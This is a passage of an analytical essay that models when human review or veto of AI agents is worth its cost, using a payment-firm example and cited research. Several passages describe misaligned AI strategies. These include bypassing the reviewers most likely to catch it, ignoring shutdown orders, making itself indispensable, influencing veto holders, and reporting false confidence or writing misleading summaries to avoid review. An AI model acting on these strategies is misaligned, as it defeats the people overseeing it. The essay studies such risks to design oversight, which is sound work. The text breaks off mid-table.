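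Hidden misalignment can be worse than misplaced certainty, because the AI may know that its aims differ from the person's. Suppose it values an act at +10 and knows that the person values it at −100. Waiting for a perfect reviewer is worth nothing to the AI, while waiting for one who catches 13.6% of bad acts is worth 8.64. The AI therefore gains 10 by bypassing the perfect reviewer, but only 1.36 by bypassing the weak one. Improving d could lower a, since a misaligned AI has the most to gain from avoiding the reviewers who are best at catching it.

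*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) examines a related failure in AI systems that try to learn a person's goals from the person's instructions. In its example, a risky act is worth either +2 or −50 to the person, with equal probability, and a safe act is always worth 1. The AI has a 10% chance of containing a programming error that flips a sign, so that it values the risky act at +54 when the act is really worth −50. It then takes the risky act whatever the person says, and ignores an order to shut down. This happens 5% of the time and lowers the expected value by 2.5. Since no act is worth more than 2, the other 95% of cases can add at most 1.9, so the person would be better off without the AI.

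Carey then considers some remedies:

- If the developers hard-wire the AI to obey a shutdown order, the person can ask for the safe act and shut the AI down if it begins the risky one. This is worth 0.9 on average. But if the AI can take a route on which the order never reaches it, the loss returns.
- If the developers give the AI a large reward for shutting down, even a sound AI shuts itself down and does nothing useful.
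- If they compensate the AI for whatever it would lose by shutting down, it leaves the button alone when avoiding it has a small cost, but avoids it when doing so brings a small gain.

*The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) argues that if an AI treats its goal as settled and sees no value in correction, it can pursue that goal more successfully when people are less likely to use their veto. Without disabling anything or harming anyone, it might make itself indispensable or influence the people who hold the veto. In the payment firm, the engineer would still have a working button and the authority to refuse a change, but would hardly ever use them.

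Clark acknowledges that a system with an incentive to do something may not do it. It is also disputed how many real systems treat their goals as settled. Clark cites a critic, Gallow, who finds no reason to think that an agent with randomly chosen desires is more likely than not to try to preserve itself. Evidence from current systems is mildly reassuring, since no agent in METR's list of known incidents effectively disabled a monitor.

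The possibility still affects how a firm should estimate a. The whole benefit in V comes from cases of hidden misalignment, so the formula needs the value of a for a misaligned agent. A firm that practises stopping its agent will usually practise on a sound one, so its drills may overstate a. Suppose the stop command works 90% of the time in these drills, but would work only 10% of the time against a misaligned agent that had prepared for it. The true a would then be 0.31 rather than the 0.80 estimated from the drills, and the engineer would be worth $18 per change rather than the $51 the firm expected.

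### When a well-meaning AI avoids the switch

In the original game, the person knows everything the AI knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop that assumption and find that an AI can have a reason to bypass a perfectly rational person whose goals it shares. In their main example, the person wants to delete some files, and the AI has obtained code that might do it. The person knows which version of the operating system the computer runs, but the AI doesn't. The AI knows whether the code is the older or the newer kind, but the person doesn't. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

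| Operating system | Older code | Newer code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Not running the code is worth zero. If the AI always waits for approval, a person with version 1.0 should refuse, because running unknown code is worth −1 on average. A person with version 2.0 should agree, because running it is worth +2 on average. Overall, always waiting for approval is worth 1.

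They can do better if the AI runs older code at once and asks only about newer code. The person can then infer that any request concerns newer code, and should refuse it on version 1.0 and allow it on version 2.0. The average payoff is

(3 − 1 + 0 + 5) ÷ 4 = 1.75.

The AI bypasses the person half the time, and on average the person benefits.

Some obvious remedies can backfire by making the AI ask less often. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, a person who could see only the first digit of the version number did best with an AI that always asked. When the person could see the whole number, it was best for the AI to ask about only one of the two kinds of code, and the average payoff rose from 1 to 4/3. Garber and colleagues also describe cases in which an AI asks less often because it knows less, or because it can send the person more messages.

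The model assumes that the person and the AI have the same goal, that the person is rational, that both know the rules, that they interact only once and that approval costs nothing. Under those assumptions, bypassing the person is good for the person. So a firm that catches its agent skipping an approval cannot conclude from that alone that the agent is misaligned. It also cannot safely excuse the agent, because a misaligned agent could do the same and give the same explanation.

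Garber and colleagues cite a proof by Freedman and Gleave that the main results of the original game depend on the assumption that requesting approval doesn't reduce the payoff. In the earlier example, a reduction of more than 0.49 per request would cancel everything the weak veto gained, even with few false alarms.

If the AI can pass on everything it has observed, one of the best arrangements is for it always to wait for the person's decision. The person must then be able to absorb what it passes on. Passi and Singh describe a test in which five cooperating agents looked for the two US presidents' birthplaces farthest apart from west to east. They exchanged 90 messages totalling 7,230 words, which would take about half an hour to read for someone who wanted to check a single answer.

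## What the friction costs

In the payment example, the friction is $3 per change ($2 for review and $1 for false alarms), or about $1.1 million a year at 1,000 changes a day. The firm pays this whether or not the agent is misaligned. Averaged over both possibilities, the engineer catches one harmful change for about every 147,000 reviewed. Friction on that many changes costs about $441,000, and the catch averts $8 million of harm.

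The firm pays for friction so often that small increases in it matter. If the engineer refused 20% of sound changes instead of 2%, without catching any more harmful ones, false alarms would cost $10 per change, raising the friction from $3 to $12. Each catch would then cost about $1.8 million, and the break-even prior would rise from 0.28% to 1.1%.

### The reviewer's time

Review takes less work if a person examines only the decisions most likely to be wrong. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much review 16 AI systems would need on 750 clinical audits. In one kind of audit, the system searches a patient's record to determine whether the patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. It gives a verdict and a confidence level. Verdicts above a chosen level stand, and a clinician reviews the rest.

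The team chose each system's confidence threshold using half the cases and tested it on the other half. A system qualified if the test showed with 95% confidence that at least 76% of final verdicts would be right.

Working alone, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 gave the right verdict in 72.8% of cases and Anthropic's Sonnet 5 in 72.5%. To qualify, GPT-5.4 needed a clinician to review 39.2% of cases and Sonnet 5 needed 29.6%. At ten minutes per review, GPT-5.4 would require 16 more hours of clinicians' time than Sonnet 5 for every 1,000 cases.

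Sonnet 5 needed less review because its stated confidence was a better guide to its mistakes. The verdicts that stood were right about 84% of the time for Sonnet 5 and about 78% for GPT-5.4. With clinicians getting 90% of their cases right, the overall accuracy for Sonnet 5 was

0.704 × 0.84 + 0.296 × 0.90 ≈ 86%.

The amount of review also depends heavily on the target. At a target of 85%, clinicians had to review more than 90% of cases for every system. Gemini-3.1-Pro gave only five levels of confidence, and even at a target of 76%, it met the target only if a clinician reviewed every case.

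Chatrath and colleagues assumed the clinicians' 90% success rate and did not run the reviews. If real clinicians got less than about 80% of the reviewed cases right, GPT-5.4 would no longer qualify at that amount of review. The approach has a more serious weakness against hidden misalignment, because the system's own stated confidence determines which cases reach a person. A misaligned system could avoid review of a harmful verdict by stating high confidence in it. The savings are therefore more dependable for ordinary errors than for hidden misalignment.

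*Calibrated Decisions at Scale* (2026) found even larger differences between questions about the same documents. A model read police reports of road crashes and flagged features such as animals or wrong-way driving. To make 90% of the flags correct, a person had to review between 0% and 72.2% of them, depending on the feature. Judging the flags against the incomplete codes in the crash records, rather than labels made by people, increased the review needed for all nine features, and eight then required review of essentially every flag.

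### Delay

A change can wait for hours for a review that takes a minute. Suppose changes reach the engineer at random and take 1.2 minutes each to review on average. In the simplest queueing model, an engineer who is busy for a share u of the time finishes reviewing a change, on average,

1.2 ÷ (1 − u) minutes

after it arrives. The firm can shorten the wait by hiring more engineers, but it then pays for their idle time. The next table assumes that they can't use the idle time for other work and that each hour of delay costs $10 per change.

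| Share of time the engineer is busy | Average delay | Engineer's pay per change | Cost of delay per change | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.4 minutes | $4.00 | $0.40 | $4.40 |
| 90% | 12 minutes | $2.22 | $2.00 | $4.22 |
| 99% | 2 hours | $2.02 | $20.00 | $22.02 |

When a firm keeps its engineers busy all the time, most of the cost of review comes from waiting, so the firm may think review is cheaper than it is. The $2 in the payment example leaves out waiting and idle time, so it is probably too low.

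Delays add up when an agent needs approval before each step. A 12-minute wait at each of twenty steps would delay a task by four hours. If the engineer instead holds a veto or reviews a sample of the agent's actions, the agent keeps working and the firm avoids most of the delay, but the engineer has less power to prevent harm.

In real use, delay is hard to separate from other kinds of friction. Anthropic reports that business customers who use its classifier ship about 25% more code changes. That difference may reflect less waiting, less time spent on prompts and fewer wrong refusals. Those customers may also have been faster to begin with.

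### Sound decisions blocked

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, so they refuse about 3%. Since nearly all the commands are presumably safe, the false-alarm rate can't be much above 3%. It may be lower, because some refusals stop harmful commands or safe ones the user didn't want. The 2% in the payment example is therefore plausible for people who approve commands quickly, though more suspicious reviewers would probably have a higher rate.

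The cost of a false alarm depends on what happens next. In the payment example, a false alarm costs $50 and the change is assumed to go ahead afterward. Suppose the engineer instead writes a replacement, which is one percentage point more likely than the agent's version to contain a bug costing $100,000. Each false alarm then costs another $1,000 on average. At a false-alarm rate of 2%, the friction rises from $3 to $23 per change, and at 20% it rises to $212, about four times the role's benefit.

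### When the AI is the better decider

A person who is less accurate than the AI may replace a sound decision with a worse one. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, compared human-AI teams with whichever of the two did better alone, as they had in a 2024 meta-analysis. The 2024 work combined 370 results from 106 experiments, mostly with non-generative AI. It measured differences with Hedges' g, the gap between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores. Teams did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone (g = −0.23).

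These averages hid large differences. *Confirmation bias* (2025) recounts that teams tended to lose performance on decisions but gain it when creating content. They beat both the person and the AI alone when the person was the better of the two, and usually did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. The experiments dated from 2020 to 2023, and those from 2022–23 showed no overall effect in either direction, which raised the possibility that the loss would disappear with newer systems.

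The 2026 analysis covers 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI and barely overlaps with the 2024 analysis. Teams of people and AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of the two (g = −0.35). The second figure rests on only 171 results, because few experiments tested the AI by itself. Its margin of error includes the 2024 estimate of −0.23, so it doesn't show that the loss has grown. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each step. Results also varied enormously between experiments, so a firm cannot assume that its own reviewers would lower performance by this much.

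One cause may be that people misjudge how much an AI's opinion adds to their own. Wharton Human AI Research's *Why Adding a Human Doesn't Automatically Make AI Better* describes an experiment by Alex Moehring and collaborators with hundreds of radiologists. The diagnostic AI was more accurate than about three-quarters of them, but those who could use it did no better on average than those who couldn't. They gave its predictions too little weight, and they counted some evidence twice because they overlooked that its predictions were often based on the same information as their own.

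In medicine, too, AI has sometimes far outperformed people. In a 2024 experiment cited in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), physicians scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning with GPT-4's help and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. In October 2026, Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) announced results for a newer diagnostic system, MAI-DxO. The system and the physicians worked through simulated cases, and the system could ask for more information and order tests before giving a diagnosis. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that MAI-DxO was right on 83% of 304 complex cases, compared with 36% for physicians who could consult references. On more typical emergency cases, the system was right 80% of the time and physicians 47%.

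The study compared the system with individual physicians. It did not test a physician's veto over the system or include specialist teams or real patients. But its figures can be used to estimate how much a veto might reduce accuracy. If a physician replaced the system's diagnosis with their own in a random tenth of the complex cases, accuracy would fall by 4.7 percentage points, from 83% to 78.3%. If the system were right only half the time, the same replacements would lower accuracy by 1.4 points.

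Real physicians would overrule wrong diagnoses more often than right ones. Suppose they overrule half of the wrong ones and replace 36% of those with the right diagnosis. If the system is right with probability A, the veto adds (1 − A) × 0.5 × 0.36 to accuracy and subtracts A times the share of right diagnoses that physicians overrule. It lowers accuracy overall once that share exceeds 0.18 × (1 − A) / A, a limit that shrinks quickly as the AI improves.

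| Accuracy of the AI | Share of right diagnoses physicians can overrule before accuracy falls |
|---|---|
| 50% | 18% |
| 83% | 3.7% |
| 95% | 0.9% |

Physicians who overruled 5% of right diagnoses would lower MAI-DxO's accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points, or 11 more wrong diagnoses per 1,000 patients. Protection against hidden misalignment might justify that loss only if the stakes were very high. With the payment example's values for p, h, d and a, the veto would avert the equivalent of one harmful act in about 184,000 decisions, while causing about 2,000 additional wrong diagnoses.

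A physician can reduce this harm by sending a suspicious diagnosis for a second opinion instead of replacing it with their own. The patient then waits longer but doesn't necessarily get a worse diagnosis. Vaccaro and colleagues found better results when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task instead of repeating the same work, but the comparison was exploratory and cannot show that dividing the work caused the improvement.

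A more accurate team may still not be worth its cost. *The human-machine paradox* (Zanardelli, 2025) reports simulations in which a person and a machine working together produced less economic value than either alone when the gain in performance did not cover the added cost. In complex tasks, the team could produce more value than either alone, provided that each partner improved the other's work.

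### Who pays and who benefits

The calculations so far have counted harm to everyone, but a firm that counts only its own losses may reach a different answer. Suppose the payment firm would bear 5% of the $10 million loss from a harmful change, while its customers and other businesses bore the rest. Reviewing a change averts an expected $54.40 of harm, but only $2.72 of that would fall on the firm. Because the friction costs $3, the firm would save money by dropping the engineer, although society would lose about $51 per change. The firm's break-even prior is about 5.5%, while society's is 0.28%. If the firm bore 20% of the loss, its break-even prior would be about 1.4%.

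Competition can make this worse. In an example with two such firms, each bears 5% of the harm from its own agent and 5% of the harm from its rival's. The table shows the first firm's gain or loss per change.

| | Rival reviews | Rival doesn't review |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm reviews** | +$2.44 | −$0.28 |
| **Firm doesn't review** | +$2.72 | $0 |

Both firms gain if both review, but each is 28 cents better off if it stops, whatever the other does. The temptation to stop is stronger if a firm that reviews alone also loses customers to a faster or cheaper rival. States can face the same problem. A state that requires human approval for its military or its companies bears the delay itself, but averting a catastrophe might protect many countries.

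The conflict is weaker when a firm would suffer most of the harm itself, or when customers will pay more for careful review. Otherwise, liability can make the firm pay for harm to others. If the payment firm had to compensate everyone its agent harmed, its private break-even prior would fall to 0.28%, the same as society's.

It matters who is liable. De Chiara, Manna and Singh (2025), in *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*, model a person who uses an AI's recommendation to decide whether to go ahead with a risky activity. The AI is sometimes unreliable, in which case its recommendation is random, and the person can pay to check it. For example, suppose the activity earns the person $100 but has a 30% chance of doing $1,000 of harm to others. If the AI is unreliable 10% of the time, 5% of its recommendations are unreliable advice to go ahead. A check that exposes half of these, and leads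 the person to stop, is worth

0.05 × 0.5 × (0.30 × $1,000 − $100) = $5.

If the person using the AI is liable, they will pay up to $5 for the check. If the developer is liable and the person doesn't care about their reputation, the check is worth nothing to them, because they would earn the $100 even after learning that the advice was unreliable.

Developer liability instead gives the developer a reason to make the AI more accurate. De Chiara and colleagues find that user liability is better only when checking is important enough. They also find that once the technology is accurate enough, people can stop checking and the developer should be liable. That conclusion applies better to hallucinations than to hidden misalignment, because an AI could be accurate in every test and still have a concealed aim.

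Liability also fails when nobody can trace the harm or the firm cannot pay for it. A firm with $1 million in assets can lose only $1 million, so it would drop the engineer at any prior below about 2.8%, ten times the social break-even point.

Common rules don't depend on a firm being able to pay for a disaster. If every payment firm must employ a reviewer, none loses customers to a rival by employing one. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) cites Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which sets a common requirement for human oversight of high-risk systems. But a firm could comply by employing someone who approves everything, and the rule would then add cost without preventing harm.

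A uniform rule also imposes friction where review isn't worth it. It would waste about $2.46 per change to the payment firm's internal reporting tool, whereas liability would leave the firm free to skip the review. Rival states also can't easily check whether each other's reviewers read what they approve.

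## Which terms decide the answer

The benefit of a human decision role is the product p·h·d·a·L, so a 10% rise in any term raises the benefit by 10%. In the payment example, the benefit would rise from $54.40 to about $60 per change if the prior were 5.5% instead of 5%, or if a harmful change cost $11 million instead of $10 million. But the terms differ in how uncertain they are and in how far anyone can change them. A firm might know its engineer's detection chance to within a factor of three, yet not know whether a misaligned agent would do harm once in 1,000 changes or once in 100,000.

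### A sensitivity analysis

The earlier table of break-even points varied one term at a time. *sensobol* (2021) warns that this method explores few of the possible combinations and cannot show how terms interact. Global sensitivity analysis varies all the terms at once and calculates how much of the uncertainty in the result comes from each.

The result of interest here is the ratio of benefit to friction, which is above 1 when the role is worth its cost. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

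log(benefit ÷ friction) = log p + log h + log d + log a + log L − log(friction)

If the terms vary independently, the variance of this sum is the sum of their variances. Suppose each term has a log-uniform range, so it is as likely to lie between 1 and 10 as between 10 and 100. A range spanning w powers of ten then has a variance of w²/12, so doubling w quadruples the term's contribution to the total variance. The ranges below are illustrative and draw loosely on the evidence about each term.

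| Term | Range | Powers of ten | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stakes, L | $100,000 to $10 billion | 5.0 | 54% |
| Harm rate, h | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 100 | 3.0 | 19% |
| Prior, p | 0.1% to 30% | 2.5 | 13% |
| Friction | $0.50 to $50 | 2.0 | 9% |
| Detection chance, d | 5% to 66% | 1.1 | 3% |
| Power to act, a | 10% to 95% | 1.0 | 2% |

The median ratio is about 1.9, and the role is worthwhile in about 55% of combinations. But the middle 90% of ratios run from about 0.001 to about 3,000. *sensobol* mentions the "destructive honesty" of such analyses, which can reveal so much uncertainty that a model is of little use for policy. These ranges alone are not enough to tell whether a typical role is worthwhile.

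The median benefit is about $10 per decision, but the average is about $5,900, and nine-tenths of that average comes from cases where more than $1 billion is at stake. This kind of gap is why *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018), a paper on the chance of life elsewhere in the galaxy, warns against multiplying single best guesses, which treats every guess as certain. In its toy example, each factor could be anything from 0 to 0.2. Multiplying the midpoints gives one in a billion, which is also the average product, but the median product is only about one in 11 billion because a single very low factor is enough to make the product tiny.

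Firms can find out how much is at stake in a job before deciding whether to have a human review it, so they rarely have to apply one rule to every use of AI. A firm that did have to, and cared only about expected value, would require a reviewer everywhere to guard against a few enormous losses.

The next table shows how the shares depend on the ranges. Its last row is for a firm that already knows its job fairly well, with L between $3 million and $30 million and friction between $1 and $10.

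| Ranges | L | h | p | Friction | d | a |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 54% | 19% | 13% | 9% | 3% | 2% |
| L no higher than $100 million | 30% | 30% | 20% | 13% | 4% | 3% |
| h as low as 1 in 10 million | 40% | 40% | 10% | 6% | 2% | 2% |
| d as low as 0.1% | 47% | 17% | 12% | 8% | 15% | 2% |
| One well-understood job | 5% | 47% | 32% | 5% | 6% | 5% |

Differences in expected value between jobs come mostly from the stakes. Within one job, most of the uncertainty is about the agent. Detection matters more than it appears to in the first row if a misaligned agent could hide its harm so well that a reviewer would notice only one case in 1,000.

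### Two rankings

Whether a role is worth having depends mostly on the stakes, the harm rate and the prior, which together account for about 87% of the variance in the main analysis. The people who design the role have little control over these terms. The prior and the harm rate depend on the agent, and the stakes depend on the job, though a firm can sometimes lower the stakes by limiting what the agent is allowed to access.

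If the terms are ranked by what designers can improve, detection and power to act come first. According to Gaube and colleagues, detection depends on whether signs of trouble are accessible, observable and timely, and on the reviewer's training, motivation and attention. Designers can work on all of these, as well as on the reviewer's authority and means of stopping the agent.

Raising both terms from the bottom of their ranges to the top multiplies the benefit by about 125, while doing the same with p, h and L multiplies it by 30 billion. Better design therefore reverses the answer only when a job is already near break-even. The next table uses the p and h values from the payment example and friction of $3 per change.

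| Loss from a harmful change | Benefit with d = 13.6%, a = 0.8 | Benefit with d = 66%, a = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million (payment system) | $54.40 | $313.50 |
| $100,000 (reporting tool) | $0.54 | $3.14 |
| $10,000 | $0.05 | $0.31 |

An excellent reviewer would just about cover their own cost on the reporting tool, but could not where a harmful change costs $10,000. On the payment system, the engineer was already worth having, and better detection adds another $259 per change, about five times the role's original value. The firm should therefore put most of its effort on the payment system into improving detection, even though detection contributes only 3% of the variance.

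### What measuring each term would be worth

A term can have a large effect on a result without affecting the decision. Straub, Betz and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity measures for engineering and environmental decision support*, therefore recommend measuring information value, the average gain from learning a term's true value before deciding. It is zero if no plausible value would change the choice. *Efficient Estimation of the Value of Information in Monte Carlo Models* (2013) also distinguishes a term's effect on the result from its effect on the best decision.

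In an example from Straub and colleagues, three protection systems cost €13 million, €15 million and €17 million. The expected damage is €5.31 million with the cheapest, €0.84 million with the middle one and €0.12 million with the most expensive, so the middle one has the lowest total cost. Learning the exact strength of the cheapest system would be worth €459,000, because it might turn out to be strong enough, while learning the strength of the most expensive would be worth nothing. The cost of a failure is uncertain by about a third, but knowing it exactly would be worth only €2,000.

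The same calculation for the payment firm treats one term as unknown within its range from the main analysis and keeps the others at their example values.

| Unknown term | Share of variance | Chance that learning it changes the decision | Information value per change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm rate, h | 19% | 25% | $0.39 |
| Stakes, L | 54% | 15% | $0.23 |
| Prior, p | 13% | 18% | $0.20 |
| Friction | 9% | 0% | $0 |
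| Detection chance, d | 3% | 0% | $0 |
| Power to act, a | 2% | 0% | $0 |

At 1,000 changes a day, learning p exactly would be worth about $73,000 a year. That is the most the firm should pay for evidence about p if it is only deciding whether to keep the engineer. The sum is small because the engineer is worth keeping for most plausible values of p.

*Methods to Quantify the Importance of Parameters for Model Updating* lists what makes a term worth measuring: how uncertain it is, how strongly it affects the net benefit, and how uncertain the decision is. If a harmful change cost $1 million instead of $10 million, p would have less effect on the net benefit, but learning it would be worth $1.24 per change, about six times as much as at $10 million. The decision would be much closer because keeping the engineer would be worthwhile on average but not at most possible values of p. For the reporting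 tool, where review is almost never worth its cost, learning p would be worth a fifth of a cent.

The table's zero for detection applies only to the decision whether to have an engineer at all. Suppose the firm is also considering a tool that would raise d to 40% and cost $60 per change. The firm thinks the engineer's current d is equally likely to be 6% or 30%. The tool would gain the firm $76 per change at 6% and lose it $20 at 30%. Without further evidence, the firm would buy the tool for an average gain of $28. If it measured d first, it would buy the tool only if d were 6%, and the average gain would rise to $38. The measurement is therefore worth $10 per change, far more than anything in the table, and a few hundred planted test cases would be enough to distinguish the two rates.

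Measuring p is harder, and a mistake there does more harm. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that when AI agents do the research on aligning later systems, the results could look compelling and still contain critical errors that neither people nor agents spot, even if no agent sabotages the research. The developers would then be confident in a misaligned system. Suppose the payment firm drops its engineer after a study puts p at 0.1%. The firm saves about $1.90 per change if the study is right, but loses about $323 per change if p is really 30%. One such mistake in every 170 studies would cancel the savings.

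### When the terms depend on each other

The sensitivity analysis treated the terms as independent, but a more capable misaligned system could probably do more damage, hide it better and resist correction better. That would raise L and lower d and a. The next table gives an invented example, with p and h as before.

| Capability of the agent | L | d | a | Benefit per change | Expected loss that remains |
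|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | $1 million | 40% | 0.9 | $18.00 | $32 |
| Middling | $10 million | 13.6% | 0.8 | $54.40 | $446 |
| High | $100 million | 1% | 0.1 | $5.00 | $4,995 |

The engineer adds the most value when the agent is moderately capable. With the highly capable agent, the stakes are ten times as high, but the engineer's benefit barely offsets the friction. If all three capability levels are equally likely, the average benefit is about $26. Averaging L, d and a separately and then multiplying the averages would give $202, nearly eight times the correct figure.

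Variance shares are also harder to interpret when inputs depend on one another. *Estimating Decision Uncertainty from Preference Uncertainty* (2026), a paper on vehicle design, uses Shapley values in that case. These split the variance by averaging what each input adds over every order in which someone could learn the inputs. A firm could instead treat the agent's capability as a separate input, since it affects the other three.

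Safeguards can depend on each other too. Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, comments on a model by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne in which humanity survives powerful AI if any one of four safeguards works: a technical barrier, a ban, alignment or oversight. If each has a 50% chance of failing given that the ones before it failed, the chance of disaster is 0.5⁴, or 6.25%. But the best oversight methods may rely on aligned AI, so they would fail whenever alignment did. If half of oversight's chance of success comes from such methods, oversight has only a 25% chance of working if the other three safeguards have failed, and the chance of disaster rises to 9.4%.

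An engineer who reviews code by reading AI-written summaries has the same problem. If the agent's own model writes the summaries, a value of d measured on honest summaries will be too high for a misaligned agent.

### How large the stakes can get

The $10 billion upper limit for L was arbitrary. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) derive conditions under which the harm from misalignment can grow without limit. In their model, a person cares about several things, and an AI works towards a goal that includes only some of them. Because resources are limited, the AI can eventually improve the things in its goal only by running down the things left out.

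In one of their examples, the designers of a content recommendation system care equally about advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity of content and community well-being, and the squares of the four scores cannot add up to more than 100. The best mix scores 5 on each, for a total of 20. A system told to maximise only revenue and engagement would push those to about 7.1 each and let the other two fall to zero, for a total of 14.1.

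The loss there is modest because the neglected scores stop at zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that it can exceed any given amount under two conditions:

- Pushing the world too far in any direction is either impossible or bad. Mathematically, the feasible states above any given level of value form a closed and bounded set.
- At least one thing the goal omits can fall far enough.

The first condition holds, for instance, if the values of the different things add up and so do their costs, each extra unit brings less value for its cost than the last, and the cost of an extra unit never approaches zero. Suppose two goods, x and y, trade off one for one and have a total value of −e⁻ˣ − e⁻ʸ, and an AI cares only about x. At the start, x = −2 and y = 2, so the value is −7.5. As the AI shifts resources from y to x, the value rises to −2 after two units, returns to −7.5 after four, and falls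 to about −22,000 after twelve. It keeps falling for as long as y can.

L therefore depends on how long a system runs unchecked, which gives human decision roles another use. If a person can check the state of the world at regular intervals and change the AI's goal or switch it off, loss is no longer guaranteed. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that, under some conditions, the person can guarantee improvement. The person must keep resetting the goal to cover what matters most at that moment, and the AI must not waste resources, interfere with the resets, or change the world too fast for people to react.

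The person in this model sees everything (d = 100%), and the AI has an incomplete goal but no hidden one. The result therefore gives weaker support for keeping an engineer who notices 13.6% of harm. Without the assumption about waste, switching the AI off immediately is the only guaranteed way to avoid a loss.

### Tiny chances of enormous losses

If L has no upper limit, the formula can justify any amount of friction. Suppose an AI spelling checker has a one-in-a-million chance of being misaligned, and a misaligned one has a one-in-a-billion chance of causing a catastrophe in any single correction. If someone values humanity's future at $100 quintillion, and a reviewer has the engineer's d and a, the reviewer's approval is worth $10,880 per correction, which seems absurd.

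In Bostrom's *Pascal's mugging* (2009), a mugger without a weapon asks the mathematician Pascal for his wallet and promises to repay him by magic. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger is telling the truth at one in 10 quadrillion. The mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion extra days of happy life for a wallet worth one such day. The expected gain is nearly 100 days, so Pascal hands over the wallet. *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* replaces the magic with more realistic premises, that the long-term future could be enormous and that everyday actions have a minute chance of affecting it. Jeffrey Sanford Russell considers losses as well as gains, and asks whether people should make significant sacrifices to lower the chance of an extreme disaster very slightly.

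Ignoring small probabilities has its own drawback, which applies to losses as well as gains. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, imagine a dying person with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil repeatedly offers to multiply the years by ten in return for cutting the chance that the ticket works by 0.1%. Each trade looks good, but after 50,000 of them the ticket has less than one chance in 10²¹ of working. Anyone who objects to the final ticket must either reject some trade, however much it offers for a tiny extra risk, or deny that a series of improvements is an improvement overall.

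According to a forum summary of *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, Christian Tarsney recommends that sceptics take a middle position, on which people may decline such gambles but don't have to.

One response is to cap the loss, L. A payment agent can lose only the money it can access, and the firm can reduce that amount. For a system that could endanger everyone, the cap would have to rest on the ethical claim that each additional harm matters less than the one before. Beckstead and Thomas are especially sceptical of this claim, because additional years of bad life do not seem to become less bad.

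The break-even test is more practical because it turns an extravagant claim into a number that people can judge. Bailey's *How much should we pay to avoid the tiny risk* reports a dispute between the economists Weitzman and Nordhaus over catastrophic risk. Nordhaus objected that, by Weitzman's reasoning, the world should spend $10 trillion to prevent a one-in-100-billion chance of an asteroid strike. That spending would break even only if the strike were as bad as losing $10²⁴. Anyone who thinks a strike would be less bad than that has a reason not to spend the money. At the time, humanity was spending perhaps $4 million a year on the asteroid threat, though that may only be because people neglect such risks.

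The test is less helpful when the break-even probability is very small, because nobody can tell whether the real probability is higher or lower. In Grossi's example, adding one unknown way for humanity to survive, with a 50% chance of working, lowers the modelled chance of disaster from 6.25% to about 3.1%. Adding four such ways lowers it to 0.39%. The evidence doesn't determine how many to include. The problem is milder for hidden misalignment in a payment agent, because the break-even prior is 0.28%.

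Comparing safeguards avoids much of the difficulty, because the same L multiplies the benefit of each. Suppose an automated classifier costs 5 cents per change, catches 89% of harmful changes and averts the same share of the harm from each one it catches as the engineer does. It reduces the expected loss about 390 times as much per dollar as the engineer does, whether L is $10 million or $10 quadrillion. A firm with a limited budget should buy the classifier first and judge the engineer by how much they further reduce the expected loss.

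Review can also cause a catastrophe, if a reviewer wrongly blocks a correction or code change that would have prevented one. In the spelling example, with 2% of sound corrections blocked, the case for review disappears if one wrong refusal in 184 trillion leads to a loss of the same size. Nobody can estimate such a small probability well enough to rule that out. Duffey (2026), in *Admissibility Alignment*, argues that any safeguard which blocks actions on predicted harm has to trade false alarms against catastrophic risks, and that how to make this trade is a matter of values. Some people would add a separate rule to expected value that gives the worst outcomes extra weight.

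When the probability is not tiny, a huge L is often a better reason not to use the agent than to have a person review its work. If a harmful change to the payment system cost $10 billion, the firm would still face an expected loss of $445,600 per change with the engineer reviewing them.

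## How the answer changes with deployment scale

So far, an engineer has examined every change the payment agent makes. Deployment scale, N, is the number of decisions all copies of a system make in a given period. If people review every decision equally well and harmful acts are independent of each other, the role's total value is N × V. At 1,000 changes a day, the benefit is $54,400 and the friction is $3,000. At 100,000 changes a day, both are a hundred times larger. The benefit is still about eighteen times the friction, so scale doesn't change whether the role is worth keeping.

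At a large enough scale, people can't review every decision. Review capacity, R, is the number of decisions the available people can examine in a given period. At 1.2 minutes per review, 25 engineers working eight-hour days can examine 10,000 decisions a day. If the agent made 100 million decisions a day, the firm would need 250,000 engineers to examine them all.

### From blocking acts to finding the fault

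Suppose R stays at 10,000 a day and the team picks the decisions it reviews at random. With h still at 1 in 1,000 and d at 13.6%, a misaligned agent has about a 26% chance of getting through 10,000 reviews uncaught, as the earlier calculation for a clean record found. The chance that the team catches at least one harmful act in a day is therefore

1 − (1 − h·d)ᴿ = 1 − (1 − 0.000136)¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 74%.

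This formula does not include N, so the team sees about ten harmful acts a day whether the agent makes 10,000 decisions or 100 million. Similarly, an opinion poll of 1,000 people is about as accurate for a large country as for a small one.

| Decisions a day, N | Harmful acts a day | Share of harm blocked directly | Daily chance of at least one catch | Average harmful acts up to the first catch |
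|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 | 11% | 74% | 7 |
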